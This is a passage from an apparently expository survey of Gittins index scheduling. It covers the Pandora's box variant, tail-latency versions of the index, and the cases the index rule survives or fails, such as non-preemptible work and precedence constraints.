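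The best-known problem of this type is a variant of Pandora's box. In the original, by the economist Martin Weitzman, a searcher faces closed boxes with random rewards. The searcher pays to open a box and see its reward, may open as many as they like, and keeps one reward at the end. A box's index is the smallest guaranteed reward that would make opening it not worthwhile. The index theorem covers the original problem as a special case.

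In the variant, the searcher may also take a box without opening it. Scully and Terenin use two boxes, each of which costs 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing with equal probability, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The indices are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2.

The Gittins policy opens box 2 and, if it is empty, opens box 1, for an expected value of 7.4. But when box 2 is empty, the searcher gains nothing by paying to look inside box 1, because they will take whatever it contains. Taking box 1 unopened raises the expected value to 8.2. If the searcher already had a reward of 10, opening box 1 would be worthwhile.

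Fu and colleagues proved that this variant is NP-hard. They also found a method that comes as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, as did Beyhaghi and Cai. Both groups showed that the optimal policy has two phases and that the second is the Gittins policy. The difficult part is deciding when to switch.

Another approach is to fix one way of working on each job in advance, possibly at random, and then apply the Gittins policy. If scaling the rewards by a fixed factor would make up for the lost choice in each job on its own, whatever the alternative to working on it, then the whole policy is within that factor of the optimum. Scully and Terenin report that many jobs that fail Whittle's condition meet this weaker one.

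### Very long delays

A service provider may promise that 99 per cent of requests will finish within a certain time. The average then matters less than the chance of a very long delay, and a policy that minimises the average can make long delays more common.

In a queue of A's at load 0.8, the Gittins policy has a lower mean response time than first-come first-served, but standard approximations for long delays give a different ranking:

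| Chance that a job takes more than | Gittins | First-come first-served |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 200 hours | 0.011% | 0.0035% |

Under first-come first-served, a job waits only for the work that was there when it arrived. The chance that it takes longer than t hours eventually falls like exp(−γt), where γ is the positive solution of

γ = λ(E[exp(γX)] − 1).

Here γ is about 0.052. Under the Gittins policy, a long job also waits while later arrivals get their trial hours, which reduces the rate to γ − λ(exp(γ) − 1), or about 0.043.

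If durations are known, serving the job with the shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) gives the lowest mean delay. The longest jobs can run only when no shorter job is waiting, so they may wait until almost all the others have finished. Scully and Terenin note that when durations are light-tailed (very long jobs are exponentially rare), SRPT has the highest possible chance of extreme delays.

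The ordinary index doesn't work when there is a penalty for exceeding a time limit, because a job's time in the system grows even while nobody works on it. Discounting takes this time into account, but it shifts the job's priority in the wrong direction. A job that is already late has little value left to lose, so it becomes less urgent.

*A Gittins Policy for Optimizing Tail Latency* (Harlev, Yu and Scully, 2025) reverses the sign of the discount rate. The penalty for a job with response time T is exp(γT), so each further hour of delay adds more than the last. An index still works because the weights of all waiting jobs grow by the same factor as time passes, so their relative order doesn't change.

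The swap argument shows what the new index looks like. Let D be the time that the worker spends on a stretch of work. For a job that arrived a hours ago, the priority of the stretch is

exp(γa) · E[exp(γD), counted only if the job finishes] / (E[exp(γD)] − 1),

and the index is the highest such value over all stopping rules. In the queue of A's, the fraction is 9.9 for a new job's trial hour and 2.9 for an old job that needs eight more hours. The new job should go first unless the old one arrived more than about 23 hours earlier. Under the ordinary index, the new job would go first however long the old one had been there.

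First-come first-served already makes the chance of a long delay fall at the exponential rate γ, and no policy can make it fall faster. A policy can still lower the constant C in C · exp(−γt), which approximates the chance of a delay longer than t. Harlev and colleagues proved that, when durations are unknown, their policy has the lowest possible C for most common light-tailed distributions. In their simulations it did better than first-come first-served, with larger gains when durations varied more.

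The average of exp(γT) is infinite under every policy, so the analysis uses slightly smaller rates and takes a limit. The resulting index depends on the arrival rate, unlike the ordinary index, because γ does. No policy can be best for both light and heavy tails. For an important class of heavy-tailed durations, processor sharing and least-age-first already make extreme delays as rare as possible in the limit.

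### Changes the index survives

The index rule still works when parts of a job can't be interrupted, as long as the index is computed using only the times at which the worker is allowed to stop. Suppose the worker can't interrupt A during its first u hours, for u between 1 and 9. A trial now takes (1 + u)/2 hours on average and still has an even chance of success, so its ratio is 6/(1 + u). With u = 2, A's index is 2 and B's is 1.5, so the worker should start with A, and the expected cost is 75. With u = 3, the indices are equal and both orders have an expected cost of 78.

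The index rule also still works under some precedence constraints, which require one job to be finished before another can start. Suppose finishing A makes a one-hour job of weight 18 available. We can treat the two as a single job that yields a reward of 6 when A finishes and 18 at the end. If A is unfinished after its trial hour, the pair has an index of 24/9, or about 2.67, instead of A's own 0.75. The worker should therefore continue with A rather than switch to B. Continuing with A gives a total cost of 318, compared with 360 for doing B next.

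A job may also release several others when it finishes. Gideon Weiss called this model a branching bandit and proved that an index policy is optimal for it with discounting and finitely many states. Scully and Terenin know of no proof for branching bandits as general as the one for ordinary jobs.

The index rule also remains optimal under some restrictions on which jobs the worker may select. Suppose an engineer is choosing links for a network that must contain no loops, and has to pay to learn the value of each link. If the values were known, the engineer could keep adding the most valuable link that didn't close a loop. Singla showed that the same procedure is optimal for unknown values, with the Gittins index in place of the value.

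The index rule also fails if a job has to wait for two others. Suppose a valuable job can start only after two preparatory jobs, which are worth nothing on their own. Finishing one makes the other more urgent, so the other's priority depends on more than its own state. The worker could treat all three as one large job, but would then have to choose which preparatory job to do first, and the index rule is guaranteed to work only if that choice satisfies Whittle's condition.
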